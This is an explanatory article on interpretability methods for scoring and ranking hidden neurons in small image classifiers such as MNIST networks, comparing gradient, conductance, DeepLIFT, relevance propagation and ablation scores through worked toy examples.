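# Ranking neurons in small neural networks, and what toy tasks can show about interpretability methods

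## What does it mean to rank the neurons of a small network?

Ranking the neurons of a neural network means scoring each hidden neuron by how much it matters, then sorting the neurons by score. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the name of what the picture shows, using layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. The hidden neurons are the ones between the input and the output. An automatic training procedure uses examples to determine what they calculate, and nobody specifies it by hand. The resulting network often works well, but its builders have little idea which neurons do what.

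Each neuron is given a number called its importance score. Methods differ in what this score measures, so two methods can give the same neuron different scores without either being wrong. Researchers often try such methods first on networks small enough to analyze completely.

### One digit through the network

A scanned handwritten 4 can be stored as a grey image 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the image is a list of 784 numbers. A typical small network for reading such digits has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and ten outputs, one per digit. This is written 784-100-100-10. Researchers still use networks of this shape. *rSDNet* (2026), which deals with training on mislabelled and tampered data, has one with two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

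Every neuron in the first hidden layer receives all 784 pixel values. It multiplies each value by a weight, a number belonging to that one connection, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, its bias. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise it outputs the total unchanged. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the whole calculation for neuron $j$ is

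$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ji}$ the weight on it, $b_j$ the bias, and $a_j$ the neuron's activation for this image. In their course notes, Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with no bias. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, and that is its activation. Another neuron in the same layer has three negative weights, reaches a total of about −3.02, and so outputs zero. For this particular input, deleting that second neuron would change nothing at all.

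The second hidden layer does the same with the hundred activations of the first. (Without ReLU the extra layer would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.) The output layer then forms ten more weighted sums, this time without ReLU. These are the logits, the network's raw scores for the ten digits. Suppose the image of a 4 gets a logit of 6 for "4", 4 for "9" and 0 for everything else. A formula called softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

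$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Here it gives about 87% for "4" and 12% for "9", and the other eight digits share the remaining 2% or so.

The network has 89,610 weights and biases, and the weights start out as random numbers. Training runs an image with a known label through the network and computes a loss, which grows as the probability the network assigns to the right label shrinks. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight and bias. Training shifts each weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more images. The same calculus gives the gradient of a logit with respect to a hidden neuron's activation, which many importance scores use.

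Networks for harder images usually contain convolutional layers, whose basic unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces a map of numbers. Feucht and Bau note some disagreement over whether "neuron" should mean the filter or one position in its map. Rankings of neurons in convolutional networks often score whole filters.

### The images

Three public collections of labelled images recur throughout this work.

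| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | digits 0 to 9 | ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags | ten kinds of animals and vehicles |
| One image | 28 × 28, grey (784 numbers) | 28 × 28, grey (784 numbers) | 32 × 32, colour (3,072 numbers) |
| Training / test images | 60,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 91–94% | about 84% | about 37% |

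MNIST dates from the late 1990s. Fashion-MNIST copies its format exactly, so a researcher can swap one for the other by changing a single web address. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, who worked for the clothing retailer Zalando, introduced it in *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) because they wanted a harder dataset that was just as convenient.

The last row of the table is for a linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class and picks the largest. This is enough to classify more than 90% of MNIST digits correctly. Xiao and colleagues measured about 91% with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, while Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, got 94%. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, found that for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, a single flat boundary separates every training image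 of one digit from every training image of the other. The seven exceptions include 3 and 5, and 4 and 9. No digit can be separated from the other nine together by a single flat boundary.

So the hidden neurons add fairly little to accuracy on MNIST. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a single layer of 100 ReLU neurons raised accuracy to about 97% on MNIST and from 84.2% to 87.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

CIFAR-10 is harder, because a cat can be any colour and sit anywhere in the frame. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) lists an accuracy of 37.3% for raw pixels, a figure from the report that introduced the dataset, Krizhevsky's *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009). Guessing would score 10%. Fully connected networks, the kind described above, had reached about 70% by the time of Lin, Memisevic and Konda's *How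 far can we go without convolution* (2015). Krizhevsky's web page for the dataset gives 82% for an early convolutional network.

### Why people rank neurons

The early landmark is Mozer and Smolensky's 1989 paper *Skeletonization*. They complained that when you open up a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo", and proposed removing some of the units. Their relevance score for a unit is the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They also considered judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights, which takes much less computation, but argued against it. Large weights can cancel each other out further on. The receiving units may already be near their maximum output, so that more input hardly changes it. And a unit with a nearly constant activation could be replaced by a bias.

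Computing the score exactly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. This was slow at the time, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated the score from a gradient. They imagined a dial on each unit, set to 1 in normal use and 0 when the unit is off, and calculated how quickly the error changes as the dial starts to turn down from 1. Their procedure was to train the network, remove the unit with the lowest score, retrain, and repeat.

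In one test, the network had to tell two groups of toy trains apart using seven features, though the right two were enough. The procedure trimmed the inputs to a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. In another test, networks trained from the start with four hidden units failed to learn the task in 17% of runs, while networks that started with eight and had four removed never failed.

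Mozer and Smolensky hoped that trimmed networks would also do better on new data, and that people could describe their behaviour with a few simple rules. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation*, from the early 1990s, also lists savings in memory and computing time as benefits. Shrinking networks, now called pruning, is still a large part of the field, and its main purpose is to let them run on phones and other modest hardware.

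Other people rank neurons to explain a network's output. If the network reads somebody's 4 as a 9, they may want to know which of the 200 hidden neurons contributed most to the mistake. Ranking can also help find faults. *Analyzing our neural network*, from the mathematics teaching site 3Blue1Brown, examines a digit-reading network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons that gets about 96% of new images right. Given an image of random noise, the network outputs "5" with high confidence, a fault that its test accuracy doesn't reveal. One can inspect all 32 hidden neurons, but in a larger network, a list of the neurons that contribute most to the false "5" would at least provide a place to start.

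### Four questions behind one word

These purposes call for different scores, because "important" can answer at least four different questions.

One property of a neuron is what it responds to. A researcher can look for the images that activate it strongly, or measure its class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. Feucht and Bau describe work from 2009 that searched for the input producing the largest activation in each neuron of an MNIST network. Neurons in early layers responded most to lines and curves in particular places, and those in late layers to whole digits. These methods don't take the neuron's outgoing weights into account, so a neuron could detect loops very well and still have no effect on the network's output.

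Neurons can also be ranked by their share in one decision. Researchers call dividing up a single output attribution. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has an activation of 1.5 for our image and a weight of 0.8 to the logit for "4". It then supplies 1.2 of that logit's 6 points. But if its weight to "9" is also 0.8, it raises both logits equally and doesn't affect which is larger, so we need to specify whether we are explaining the logit for "4" or the choice of "4" over "9".

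Mozer and Smolensky asked about performance over a whole dataset. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero or some other fixed value, running all the test images again, and seeing how far accuracy falls. The choice of measure matters here too. Feucht and Bau report that, in a network that classifies scenes, removing a single unit that responds to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. A loss confined to ski resorts would barely change the average accuracy over every kind of scene.

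A neuron's importance can also be judged by how well the network does when retrained without it. This can give a very different result from plain ablation. Setting all 200 hidden neurons of the digit reader to zero stops any information from getting from the pixels to the output, so the network gives the same answer to every image and is right about one time in ten. But a classifier trained with no hidden neurons gets at least 91%. Xiao and colleagues found that a network with 10 hidden neurons scores about 93% on MNIST, only four points less than one with 100.

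A tiny network from *Skeletonization* shows how much the answers can differ for a single neuron. It has four on/off inputs, A to D, and two hidden units. The output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs are off (the exception). After training, one hidden unit responds to the rule and the other to the exception. Averaged over 100 trained copies, the rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit only 0.17. This makes sense, since the exception unit is needed for just one of the sixteen possible inputs.

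On that one input, however, the exception unit determines the answer. It is also more selective, responding to one input pattern while the rule unit responds to four. The two units tie if they are ranked by how well the network can be retrained without them. Removing either leaves one hidden unit, which can draw only a single flat boundary among the inputs. No such boundary separates "A and B on" and "all off" from "only A on" and "only B on", so whichever unit is removed, the retrained network can at best learn the rule and miss the exception.

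Even the dataset-wide ranking depended on the error measure. When Mozer and Smolensky scored the same networks with squared error instead of absolute error, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. Training had already brought the errors on the fifteen ordinary cases close to zero, and squaring made them so small that they barely affected the scores.

An ablation test can also miss neurons that have a large share in a decision. Suppose two identical neurons each add 2 points to the logit for "4" on an image where "4" leads by 3. With either one removed, "4" still wins by a point, so a test that removes one neuron at a time would score both at zero.

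### Why small networks

A small network is useful because one can ask all of these questions about every neuron in it. Ablating each of the 200 hidden neurons in turn and rerunning the 10,000 test images takes two million passes through the network, at roughly 89,000 multiplications each. A modern graphics card does that in seconds. One can also test all 19,900 pairs of neurons, which would catch the duplicates in the last example, but not all $2^{200}$ possible subsets. In principle, one could do the same to a large network. As Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, researchers can record every activation, read every weight and silence any unit in an artificial network, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous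 in 2012, already had 60 million parameters.

Small networks are also quick to train. Greydanus, who compares MNIST to the fruit fly in genetics, says a good MNIST classifier takes under a minute to train, so a hundred copies take an afternoon at most. Because each copy starts from different random weights, neuron 17 in one has no special connection with neuron 17 in the next. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks can represent much the same information overall while their individual neurons differ. A ranking from a single network may therefore reflect the task or only that one training run. Training a hundred copies lets a researcher find out which, at least for networks of this size. How well small networks represent larger ones is disputed.

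## How is one decision divided among hidden neurons?

For a neuron in the last hidden layer, activation times weight gives its exact share of the logit for "4", because only a weighted sum lies between that layer and the logits. A neuron in an earlier layer has at least one more layer of ReLUs between it and the logits, so the effect of its activation depends on the other neurons. Researchers have proposed several ways of dividing the output among such neurons, and these methods can give different answers even on a network with two hidden neurons.

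### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network with a single input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x-1), \qquad F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 1)$$

The first neuron copies the input. The second stays at zero until $x$ passes ½ and then rises twice as fast as the first. The output is their sum, capped at 1. We want to explain the output at $x = 1$ by comparing it with the output at the baseline input, $x = 0$, which serves the same purpose as a black image.

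| $x$ | 0 | ½ | ⅔ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | ½ | ⅔ | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| $F$ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 to 1, and the two neurons' shares must add up to that rise. The output reaches its cap at $x = ⅔$, so it doesn't change over the last third of the path.

In a real classifier, $F$ is usually a logit and not a probability, because scores based on a probability can shrink when neurons supply more. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give an example in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Suppose two neurons feed a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 for zero. If the neurons supply 50 and 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first neuron gets the whole increase of 0.5. If they supply 100 each, the output is still almost 1, so they split the same 0.5 and the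 first neuron's score falls to 0.25, although it now supplies twice as much.

A neuron that raises all ten logits equally has no effect on which digit the network chooses, so Shrikumar and colleagues subtract each neuron's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. Alternatively, $F$ can be the difference between two logits.

### Activation and gradient times activation

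The simplest score is the activation itself, which gives (1, 1) for our two neurons. It takes one pass through the network to compute, but it doesn't account for anything above the neuron. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the logit.

Multiplying by the gradient brings in the rest of the network:

$$\text{score}_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

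Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation estimates how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate. Computing this for all the neurons requires one forward and one backward pass. In the last hidden layer, it reduces to the neuron's activation times its weight to the output.

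In our example it gives (0, 0). At $x = 1$ the neurons add up to 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Yet the two neurons must have raised the output from 0 to 1, because nothing else in the network could have. This problem, called saturation, arises wherever the output has levelled off, which often means there is more evidence than needed.

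Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, illustrate saturation with an even smaller network, which computes $y = 2x$ and then outputs $z = \max(y, 1)$. The "max" should be "min". They write that at $x = 1$ the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, which is true of $\min(y, 1)$, whereas $\max(y, 1)$ would be 2 and still increasing.

### Internal influence

One remedy is to measure the gradient at many points between the baseline and the real input. For an image, this means starting from black and gradually turning up the brightness. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the points are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Averaging a neuron's gradient over them gives

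$$\text{influence}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

This is one form of internal influence, a measure from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018). The general definition averages the gradient over any chosen set of inputs, such as one image, all images of a class or a whole dataset.

In the example, both gradients are 1 until $x = ⅔$ and 0 after that, so the scores are (⅔, ⅔). Saturation no longer reduces them to zero. But they sum to 4/3 although the output rose by only 1, and they are equal although $h_2$ stayed constant for the first half of the path. Internal influence measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in a neuron, whether or not the neuron's activation changes.

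Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They describe a network whose hidden unit computes $-x$ and whose output simply copies that unit. As the input goes from 0 to 1 the output falls to −1, but the unit's influence is +1. They want scores to have a property called completeness, meaning that the scores in a layer add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_j \text{score}_j = F(x) - F(x')$$

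According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Leino and colleagues, however, see no reason to require it of a measure of sensitivity. They add that even in the theory of voting power, which inspired many of these methods, one standard index has this property and another doesn't.

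*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example which suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose \$100,000 in one investment grows by a factor of 1.05 while \$1,000 in another grows by a factor of 10. The first supplies \$105,000 of the final capital and the second \$10,000. The first investment ranks higher if we ask where the money came from, and the second ranks higher if we ask where to put the next dollar. Internal influence is suited to the second kind of question, but dividing up a decision that the network has already made requires an answer to the first kind.

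### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own score, conductance, builds on a method for scoring pixels called integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of pixel $i$ as the change in its brightness times its average gradient along the path:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

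A pixel affects the output only by way of the hidden neurons. The chain rule of calculus therefore splits its gradient into one term for each neuron $j$ in a layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Conductance keeps the term for a single neuron and adds it up over all the pixels:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

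This was slow to compute. For the second hidden layer of the 784-100-100-10 network, it required the derivative of each of the 100 neurons with respect to each of the 784 pixels, or 78,400 derivatives, at every point on the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found that most of this work is unnecessary. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, pixel $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$. Moving the sum inside the integral and applying the chain rule again gives

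$$\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x_i') = \frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The pixels no longer appear in the expression, which is now integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path the activations take as the image brightens. At each small step, we multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that activation, and add up the results. Completeness follows because summing over the layer gives the integral of $dF/d\alpha$, which is the total change in $F$. This requires the layer to carry everything the output depends on; if some connections bypass it, the sum omits part of the change.

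In the two-neuron example, each neuron's conductance is how far it rises before the output reaches its cap. The table shows that $h_1$ goes from 0 to ⅔ and $h_2$ from 0 to ⅓, so the conductances are (⅔, ⅓), which add up to 1. The second neuron gets less because most of its rise comes after the output has stopped responding.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ steps:

$$\text{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{x^{(k)}} \Big(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big), \qquad x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')$$

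With 10 steps the example gives (0.60, 0.20), with 20 steps (0.65, 0.30) and with 100 steps (0.66, 0.32). The totals are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.98, and their shortfall from 1 measures the approximation error. For pixel scores, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value. A network that translates text needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

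A neuron can have nonzero conductance even if it is inactive on the image being explained, because its activation may rise and then fall as the image brightens. For example, the activation might go from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and return to 0 for the real image. If the output increases one-for-one with the activation as it rises but doesn't respond as it falls, the neuron's conductance is 1.

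The usual theoretical arguments don't single out conductance as the right score either. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that methods based on paths are the only ones with completeness and three other desirable properties. They took this from an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, where extra demand never lowers the total cost. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as an input rises. They corrected it by adding a requirement that no score be negative when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. But the corrected theorem is about paths on which no value reverses direction, and hidden activations often do reverse. Dhamdhere and colleagues claimed only that their definition of conductance was natural.

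### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method in Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, also compares the input with a baseline but skips everything in between. It runs the network once on each and records how much every neuron changes. Then it works backwards from the output with numbers called multipliers, which take the place of gradients. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a function such as ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two changes:

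$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}$$

Here $z$ is the total going into the function for the actual input, and $z'$ is the total for the baseline. When they are almost equal, the ordinary gradient replaces the ratio. The multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do, and a neuron's score is its multiplier times its change in activation.

In the example, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ goes from 0 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore ½, and since both neurons changed by 1, the scores are (½, ½). They add up to 1, as conductance does, but the split is even because Rescale uses only the endpoints, where the two neurons look alike. Conductance also depends on the order in which the neurons change, and $h_1$ changes first. It is hard to say which is right, because that order comes from a brightening of the image that never happens when the network classifies it.

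Rescale's main advantage is speed. Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) scored neurons in an MNIST classifier in about 14 seconds with Rescale, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. They note that better batching would have narrowed the gap. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale scores for inputs usually correlate very closely with integrated gradients. The correlation was weaker in networks that multiply activations together, as some language networks do. Rescale also loses completeness in those networks.

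Sundararajan and colleagues object that the Rescale score can depend on how a network arranges its arithmetic. Suppose two neurons go from 0 to activations $p = 3$ and $q = 1$. One network then computes $\max(0,\ p - 1 - q)$ and another computes $\max(0,\ \max(0, p - 1) - q)$. Both give 1 here, and they agree whenever the activations are nonnegative. But Rescale scores the neurons (1.5, −0.5) in the first network and (2, −1) in the second. Integrating the gradient along a straight path gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

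Gradients, integrated gradients and Rescale all look wrong when the output equals the smaller of two activations. Both activations are necessary, but these methods assign the whole output to the smaller one. DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately and splits the credit evenly between the two activations.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

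An older method does without a baseline. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i\,w_{ki}}{z_k}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_i a_i\,w_{ki} + b_k$$

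A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above. The neuron worked out by hand in the previous section received 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606 from its three inputs, totaling 0.666. If its relevance were 1, it would pass about 0.10, −0.01 and 0.91 to those inputs.

The result for our example depends on how the network applies the cap. If a single neuron computes $\min(s, 1)$ from the sum $s = h_1 + h_2$, it splits its relevance of 1 evenly and the scores are (½, ½). But a network made of ReLUs has to build the cap another way, for instance as $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - s)$. At $x = 1$ the ReLU outputs zero, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The bias therefore receives all the relevance and the scores are (0, 0), the same as with gradient times activation.

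This holds for ReLU networks in general. We can see why by keeping track of relevance per unit of activation, $c_i = R_i / a_i$. Dividing the propagation rule by $a_i$ gives

$$c_i = \sum_k w_{ki}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,c_k$$

This is the chain rule for gradients, except that $a_k/z_k$ replaces the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU the two are identical, 1 when $z_k$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so relevance equals gradient times activation and has the same saturation problem. Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives it in a different way.

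Rewriting the rule also solves a numerical problem. When $z_k$ is close to zero, the original fraction can become enormous, so Bach and colleagues offer a version that adds a small constant to the denominator, but the constant absorbs some of the relevance. The rewritten rule doesn't need the constant for a ReLU, because the ratio $a_k/z_k$ never exceeds 1. With a sigmoid, the ratio can still become enormous, because the output is 0.5 when the input is zero. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance scores for sigmoid networks were meaningless.

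| Score | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Complete? | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 1) | no | one forward pass |
| Gradient × activation | (0, 0) | not in general | one forward and one backward pass |
| Internal influence | (⅔, ⅔) | no | $n$ forward and backward passes |
| Conductance | (⅔, ⅓) | yes, given enough steps | $n$ forward and backward passes |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (½, ½) | yes, unless activations multiply each other | two forward passes and one backward |
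| Relevance propagation | (½, ½) or (0, 0) | except for what biases and the constant absorb | one forward and one backward pass |

### Credit that belongs to a bias

A bias is part of the network and doesn't depend on the image, so it is unclear how to assign credit when a bias helps produce the output. Bach and colleagues' rule gives the bias a share $b_k/z_k$ of the neuron's relevance. If the bias is negative, the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had. At $x = 1$, for example, $h_2$ gets 2 from the input and −1 from its bias. If its relevance is ½, it passes 1 to the input and −½ to the bias.

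Large biases can also make scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper describes a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is 9.99, the output and every score are zero. When its input is 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias, while Rescale assigns 0.01 to the input.

One possible solution is to spread the bias's share evenly over the neuron's inputs, as Bach and colleagues suggest, though this assigns relevance to inputs that contributed nothing. Another is to treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This doesn't change what the network computes, but it removes the biases as separate terms, so relevance adds up exactly. We can then see how much of the decision came from the biases. In the capped example, all of it would come from them, which is accurate but useless for ranking $h_1$ and $h_2$.

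Comparing with a baseline avoids the problem, because a bias is the same in both runs and cancels when we subtract. The biases' own effect is part of the baseline output $F(x')$, which we don't divide among the neurons.

Biases also account for much of the disagreement between methods. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every activation and logit and leaves the gradients unchanged. With a black baseline, activations and logits therefore change linearly along the path from baseline to image, so gradient times activation, conductance, Rescale and relevance propagation give identical scores. The cap in our example requires a bias.

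A complete set of relevance scores can still mislead if the network was trained to produce particular scores. The relevance calculation is differentiable, so one can train a network to put its relevance in a particular place, for example on a wolf and not on the snow behind it. An attempt at this on a small problem based on MNIST failed because the network learned to do well on the relevance measure without learning to use the right part of the image.

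### Choosing the baseline

A score that depends on a baseline can change a lot when the baseline does. If we start the two-neuron example from $x' = ½$ instead of 0, the output rises only from ½ to 1. Before the output reaches the cap, $h_1$ rises by ⅙ and $h_2$ by ⅓. The conductances are now (⅙, ⅓), so $h_2$ ranks first instead of second. Rescale gives the same two numbers. Neither ranking is wrong, because they account for the output's rise from different starting points, 0 and ½.

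Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. A low output isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attribution scores would partly reflect its features. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for image networks, and Shrikumar and colleagues use one for MNIST because black is the background colour of the digits.

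Lundstrom and colleagues point out, however, that with a black baseline, any black pixel in the image gets a score of zero, even if the picture shows a blackbird. Empty areas matter in handwritten digits too. In networks trained on MNIST, Bach and colleagues found that the gap at the top of a 4 was strong evidence for "4", since a 9 would have a stroke there. They had scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1 so that blank areas could count as evidence.

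Hidden neurons can be missed in the same way. Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on the top of the image, and the neuron is active when that area is empty. Its activation stays constant along the whole path from a black baseline to an open-topped 4, so Conductance and Rescale both give it zero, although it may be the neuron that distinguishes the 4 from a 9. Using a 9 as the baseline would reveal the neuron's role.

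Others average the scores over several baselines, such as black and white images, random noise or a sample of training images. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), completeness then holds in a modified form, where the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. However, scores relative to an average of many images are harder to interpret than scores relative to a black image.

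### From single images to a ranking

These scores apply to one image at a time. To rank neurons for a class or a dataset, researchers usually average them. Lundstrom and colleagues, for instance, calculated each neuron's conductance for the network's confidence in the correct label, then averaged it over all the training images for a general ranking and over the pictures of lemons for a lemon ranking. For a convolutional filter, researchers add up the scores at all the positions in its map before averaging across images.

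Averaging influence over a class makes sense only if the same neurons matter for most images in the class. Leino and colleagues tested this on five classes in VGG16, a large image classifier. They switched off units in order of influence and measured how far the class score fell. For hidden units, a ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. For pixels it worked much worse, as expected, since the object can be anywhere in the picture.

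The results also depend on the score used to rank neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters of another large classifier for sets of five classes, then trained a simple linear classifier on the few highest-ranked filters. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for those chosen by conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With twenty filters, accuracy was 88% for conductance and 84% for gradient times activation, but roughly 20 test images per class are probably too few to tell whether that difference is real.

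An average of signed scores can also hide important neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the logit for "4" by 2 on every 4 and lowers the logit for "9" by 2 on every 9. If we score each image by the logit of its correct label, the neuron's score averages zero over the two classes, so it ranks below a neuron that adds 0.1 to every logit. Averaging absolute values would put it near the top, but the scores would no longer add up to the average change in output, and neurons whose scores fluctuate at random would also rank higher.

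How often this happens depends on the network. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that almost every filter's conductance kept the same sign across about 4,000 sentences, so signed averages would be fairly safe there. Within a single review, though, the positive and negative effects of different filters largely cancelled.

Even when the signs are consistent, sorting from highest to lowest puts the neurons that count most strongly against a class at the bottom, below those that do nothing. Leino and colleagues avoided this by keeping the units with the largest positive and largest negative influence for each of five classes, and switching off the rest of the layer. The reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaws, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% when they chose units by activation. For pelicans the figures were 95%,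 65% and 79%. They tried many combinations of how many positive and negative units to keep and reported the best, so these figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

Averaging also tends to rank neurons higher if they are useful often, like the rule unit in Mozer and Smolensky's network. Keeping every score for every image would preserve both the rare cases and the changes of sign, and this is practical for a small network because it has few scores.

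## What does removing a neuron show, and can it test a ranking?

Ablating a neuron shows how a network behaves without it. Researchers can use the resulting fall in output or accuracy as the neuron's importance score, as Mozer and Smolensky did. They can also use it to test scores calculated another way, because removing a high-ranked neuron should do more damage than removing a low-ranked one.

It is not straightforward to interpret the effect of removing a neuron, or to use that effect to test a ranking. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, setting either neuron alone to zero at $x = 1$ leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Removing one neuron at a time therefore gives scores of (0, 0), although the two neurons together account for the whole output.

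The scores can also add up to more than the output. Suppose the output is instead the smaller of the two activations, $\min(h_1, h_2)$. Removing either neuron now takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2, twice the output. Scores from single ablations are guaranteed to add up correctly only when each neuron's effect doesn't depend on the others.

### What to put in the neuron's place

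The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. In the two-neuron network, suppose the inputs in the dataset run evenly from 0 to 1, and we replace both neurons at $x = 1$:

| Replacement value | Fall in the output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 |
| Activation on the baseline input ($x = 0$) | 1 |
| Mean activation over the dataset (½ and ¼) | ¼ |
| Activations from another input, drawn at random | 5/12 on average |

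Replacing only one of the two still has no effect, whichever value we use.

Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its mean differ most when the neuron is always active. If its activation is 5 on every image, setting it to zero may severely damage the network's performance, while setting it to its mean changes nothing. The mean is therefore the better choice for finding neurons that help distinguish images. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the mean for a related reason, to preserve the average signal leaving the layer.

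Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that replacing a neuron's output with its mean did more damage to their image classifiers than replacing it with zero, so they used zero. One possible reason is that a ReLU neuron that responds to few images outputs exactly zero most of the time. The later layers were therefore trained mostly with that value, and the neuron may rarely output its mean.

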